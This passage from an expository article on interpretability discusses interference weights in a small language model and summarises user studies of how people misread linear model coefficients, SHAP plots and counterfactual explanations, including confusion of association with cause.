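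Some large virtual weights were useful. The largest ones from a feature for Chinese text pointed to Chinese punctuation and parts of Chinese characters, and they improved the predictions. A feature for line breaks in code showed another kind of failure. Its largest positive weights came from positions in the text, but a path through attention cancelled them almost exactly. The model used these weights constantly, so this is closer to noise cancellation than to interference.

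Turner and colleagues found that removing the least effective 70% of the model's 331 million virtual weights raised the loss by only 0.01, from about 3.4. Removing 85% raised it by 0.07. But in a random sample, 48% of the weights improved the predictions on average, many of them only minutely. The researchers estimate that preserving 90% of the total benefit would take 2.4% of the weights. That is about 8 million weights, almost three times the number of parameters in the model, so removing interference does not make even this tiny model easy to read. They suspect that a different choice of features would help more than a better way of ranking the weights.

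Interference weights may also matter on unusual inputs. Olah and colleagues mention the hypothesis that these weights help cause adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to make a model fail. They think it quite likely that alignment researchers can ignore interference weights, but are not fully convinced. An attacker could search for text that activates two features that never activate together on ordinary text. ERA or TWERA computed on ordinary text would give the connection between those features a score of zero.

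## Experiments with people who are shown a model's coefficients

A linear model with two weights is small enough to show on a screen beside its predictions, so researchers can test whether seeing the weights helps people understand and judge the model. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports a large early test, with four experiments on 3,800 people recruited online.

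### Apartment prices with and without coefficients

Participants estimated the prices of apartments on New York's Upper West Side with help from a linear regression. All of them saw the same eight facts about each apartment, such as its floor area and its distance from the subway, and the same prediction. For some participants the model used two of these features and for others all eight, and its coefficients were either visible or hidden. A further group had no model. The two-feature version was

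price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000,

and both versions explained 82% of the variance in prices.

The first experiment had 1,250 participants. After ten practice apartments, they worked through twelve more. For each one they guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and then estimated the price themselves. There were three main outcomes (the effect sizes follow from the test statistics in the paper):

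- **Predicting the model's output.** People who saw two coefficients came much closer than the other groups, by about 0.9 standard deviations. People who saw eight coefficients did worst, even compared with people who saw none.
- **Following the model when it helps.** On ordinary apartments the model was more accurate than the participants, who would have done better to copy it. People who saw two coefficients stayed no closer to its predictions than people who had the eight-feature model with hidden coefficients. The difference was 0.06 standard deviations and not significant.
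- **Noticing a large mistake.** The last apartment had one bedroom and three bathrooms in 726 square feet, and the two-feature formula values it at $1,516,000. People who saw coefficients corrected this less. Their estimates were about $37,000 closer to the model's prediction, or 0.2 standard deviations.

The later experiments varied the set-up:

| Experiment | Participants | What changed | Effect of visible coefficients on correcting the three-bathroom apartment |
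|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | – | Harmful |
| 2 | 750 | Prices a tenth as high | Harmful |
| 3 | 1,000 | People estimated every price before meeting the model | Not significant |
| 4 | 800 | Half the people saw a message pointing out the unusual layout | Harmful without the message, not significant with it |

The three-bathroom apartment was invented, so it has no sale price. But the two-feature model predicted $1,190,000 for a real apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms that sold for $649,000, so the model probably overvalues extra bathrooms. For the two-bathroom apartment, showing people the coefficients did not significantly change how far they departed from the model's prediction.

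Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect information overload, in which a display full of numbers distracts people from an odd apartment. The effect of the message fits this explanation. But two coefficients and a constant are not much information, and in the first experiment eight visible coefficients were not significantly more harmful than two. Seeing that the model adds $350,000 per bathroom may also make a high prediction look justified. For an even stranger apartment in the fourth experiment, with three bathrooms in 350 square feet, the message only halved the gap between people who saw coefficients and people who didn't, and a change of that size could be due to chance.

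The one clear success, predicting the model's output, requires only arithmetic. Someone can multiply three bathrooms by $350,000 without knowing whether a third bathroom raises the price of a one-bedroom apartment. Participants' own price estimates are a better test of what they learned about the market. On ordinary apartments, having a model made these estimates more accurate, but seeing its coefficients did not improve them further, and the group that saw eight coefficients had the largest errors of the four groups with a model.

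The eight-feature model would have been hard even for a statistician to interpret. To keep the two versions alike, the researchers fixed the weights on bathrooms and floor area at their values in the smaller model and fitted only the other six. The $350,000 is therefore not a least-squares estimate of what a bathroom adds with the other seven features held constant. The model also had a negative weight on the total number of rooms, much like the one on bedrooms in the earlier house price example. The researchers suggest that this weight may have confused participants or looked like an error, but the experiments did not test how participants interpreted it.

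In a pilot study, participants estimated each apartment's price before they saw the model's prediction for it, but after they had seen the model's coefficients with earlier apartments. Those who had seen two coefficients made first estimates closer to the model's predictions, so they had probably started to value each bathroom at $350,000. The researchers call this a potential benefit, which it would be for people who applied the whole formula, since it predicts well, but not for people who remembered a single weight as the market value of a bathroom.

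Visible coefficients did help the researchers, who could see that the model would overvalue extra bathrooms and used this to choose the unusual apartments. The participants were laypeople paid a flat fee of $1 to $2.50, so they had no financial reason to look for faults. An analyst whose job is to find faults might get more out of the same coefficients.

### Data scientists reading curves

Professionals also miss a lot, as Kaur, Nori and colleagues found in *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020). They observed 11 machine learning practitioners at a large technology company examining a model that predicted whether a person in 1994 US census data earned more than $50,000. Six participants had an additive model and its curves, and five had SHAP plots of a model made of many decision trees.

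The researchers had planted faults in the data, such as replacing the age of 10% of the high earners with the average age, 38, as a careless analyst might do with missing values. This produced a spike in the predictions at 38, but only four of the 11 participants questioned it. One participant did not know why age 38 had the largest positive influence, but concluded that it "makes sense". Only three noticed that the data included education twice under different names, which splits its importance between two features. On average, participants found 2.5 of six issues, although they rated their understanding of the displays at 5.6 out of 7. The pneumonia model's creators had found a similar coding error because they noticed an odd curve, but people evidently accept such curves easily.

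A survey of 197 data scientists used the same data and models. About half of them saw displays in which the researchers had rearranged the feature names to make the least important features appear the most important. People with the additive model answered more factual questions correctly than people with SHAP, felt more confident that they understood the display, and found the task less demanding. These results favour additive models, but the two groups had different models as well as different graphs, so better graph design may explain part of the advantage.

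Few people in either group understood the score axis on the plots for single features. When asked what it meant, 1.9% described it accurately and 7.5% described it partly accurately. Another 43% more or less repeated the axis title, and 47.6% did not understand it at all. Many thought the scores were the model's predictions or the true labels.

The rearranged names lowered people's confidence that the model was reasonable, but not their willingness to deploy it. Across the whole survey, about two thirds of participants rated the model's readiness for deployment above neutral. One person who saw rearranged names wrote that the result "makes actual sense". Another, who saw a correct SHAP display, thought the model was right to treat widowed people as more likely to have higher earnings, because they are more likely to inherit. Nothing in the display supported this causal explanation.

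More experienced participants read the displays more accurately and were less willing to deploy the model. Kaur and colleagues describe the negative correlation between experience and confidence as strong, but it was only −0.17 for confidence in the explanations and −0.27 for confidence in the models. Experience therefore seems to offer limited protection against misplaced confidence.

At least one later paper gives the study's favourable findings more weight than its warnings. *NODE-GAM* (2021), which presents an additive model built with deep learning, cites the improvements in accuracy, confidence and effort as evidence that people can interpret such models. It also cites a study with doctors, but its summary omits the misreadings. It does warn readers to treat the curves as associations rather than causes.

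### What readers add to a display

People can understand a display correctly and still draw conclusions it does not support. Xuan, Small and colleagues tested this in *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* (2023) with 200 people in Britain, 79% of whom reported negligible or no knowledge of machine learning. About half saw explanations of a logistic regression that predicted disease risk from seven measurements, such as glucose and body mass index (BMI), and the others saw explanations of a decision tree.

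For the regression, one explanation was the model itself, shown as its equation and a table of coefficients. Another was a bar chart of importance, which showed the absolute size of each coefficient. For every explanation, participants judged two statements as true, false or impossible to infer. The explanation gave enough information to tell whether one statement was true, such as whether glucose was the most important factor, but not the other. For the bar chart, the statement that was impossible to infer was that raising BMI and insulin would raise the predicted risk, since the bars don't show whether a coefficient is positive or negative.

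The table combines the results for both models. Most figures in the last column are estimates calculated from the paper's regression results.

| Explanation | Correct about what it shows | Recognised what it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The model itself | 50% | about 27% |
| Bar chart of importance | 68% | about 20% |
| Plot of predictions as two features vary | 85% | about 24% |
| Counterfactual | 53% | 39% |

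People who saw the model or the bars were right about the open statements less than a third of the time, which is worse than random guessing among the three answers. Those who got them wrong were also more confident than those who got them right. Some may have relied on what they already knew, since a high BMI does go with a higher risk of diabetes, one of the diseases in the study. The bars left out a fact about the model that showing the sign of each coefficient would have supplied. There is no such simple fix for a reader who wants to know how a feature relates to the disease.

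### Association or cause

The closest test of whether explanations change people's beliefs about the world used counterfactuals instead of coefficients. In *Can counterfactual explanations of AI systems' predictions skew lay users' causal intuitions*, Tešić and Hahn (2022) told participants that an AI system had predicted a salary below £30,000 for their friend Tom. Some participants also read that changing any one of nine factors would have raised the prediction. For example, the system would have predicted at least £30,000 if Tom had owned an office plant.

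Participants then rated whether they would expect employees with an office plant to earn more, and whether they would recommend that Tom buy one to raise his salary. The first question is about association and the second about cause. The studies of coefficients did not test this distinction. In both experiments, with 93 and 271 people, the explanations made participants more willing to recommend a change but did not significantly alter what they expected, compared with seeing only the system's prediction.

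The second experiment also tested a warning. Half the participants read a note about correlation and causation. For those who saw explanations, the note stated that these described correlations, not what causes higher salaries. It reduced this group's recommendations to about the level of people who had seen only the prediction. But recommendations fell for almost every factor, so the note may have made people more cautious in general without making them better at telling causes from correlates.

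A positive weight on office plants would give readers much the same information, so it could plausibly have a similar effect. But the effect might be weaker, because a number in a table lacks the "if Tom had" wording that prompts people to think about causes.

Searches have found no experiment from 2025 or 2026 that tests whether readers take a model's weight for an association or a cause, or whether a warning or a different display corrects misreadings. A related experiment from 2026 tested 1,105 readers of research abstracts. According to the summary quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Overreaching causal language in the social sciences* (2026), they often thought that abstracts with causal wording provided causal evidence, even though the underlying studies could generally show only associations. Silicon Canals reports that the readers, who each read one of 28 real abstracts, were Americans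 with at least a bachelor's degree, so a general education is evidently not enough to prevent this mistake.

Researchers make this mistake too. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) calls causal misreading of attributions pervasive and lists typical claims from published papers. One is that raising a feature by one unit would change the prediction by the amount of its attribution. This is generally wrong for a SHAP value but exactly right for a linear model's weight, so a useful warning has to be specific to the kind of score.

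Asking experts whether an explanation looks right would not establish whether it is correct. Haufe and colleagues point out that an expert may reject a correct explanation because it reflects a pattern nobody knew about.

The house price example could provide a better test. Readers would see the weight of −0.24 on bedrooms and answer four questions. Does an extra bedroom lower the model's prediction (yes)? Do houses with more bedrooms sell for less (no)? Among houses of the same size, do those with more bedrooms sell for less (yes)? Would adding a bedroom lower a house's price (impossible to infer)? If a second group also saw the correlation of +0.3 between bedrooms and price, the experiment would show whether seeing both numbers corrects the mistake.
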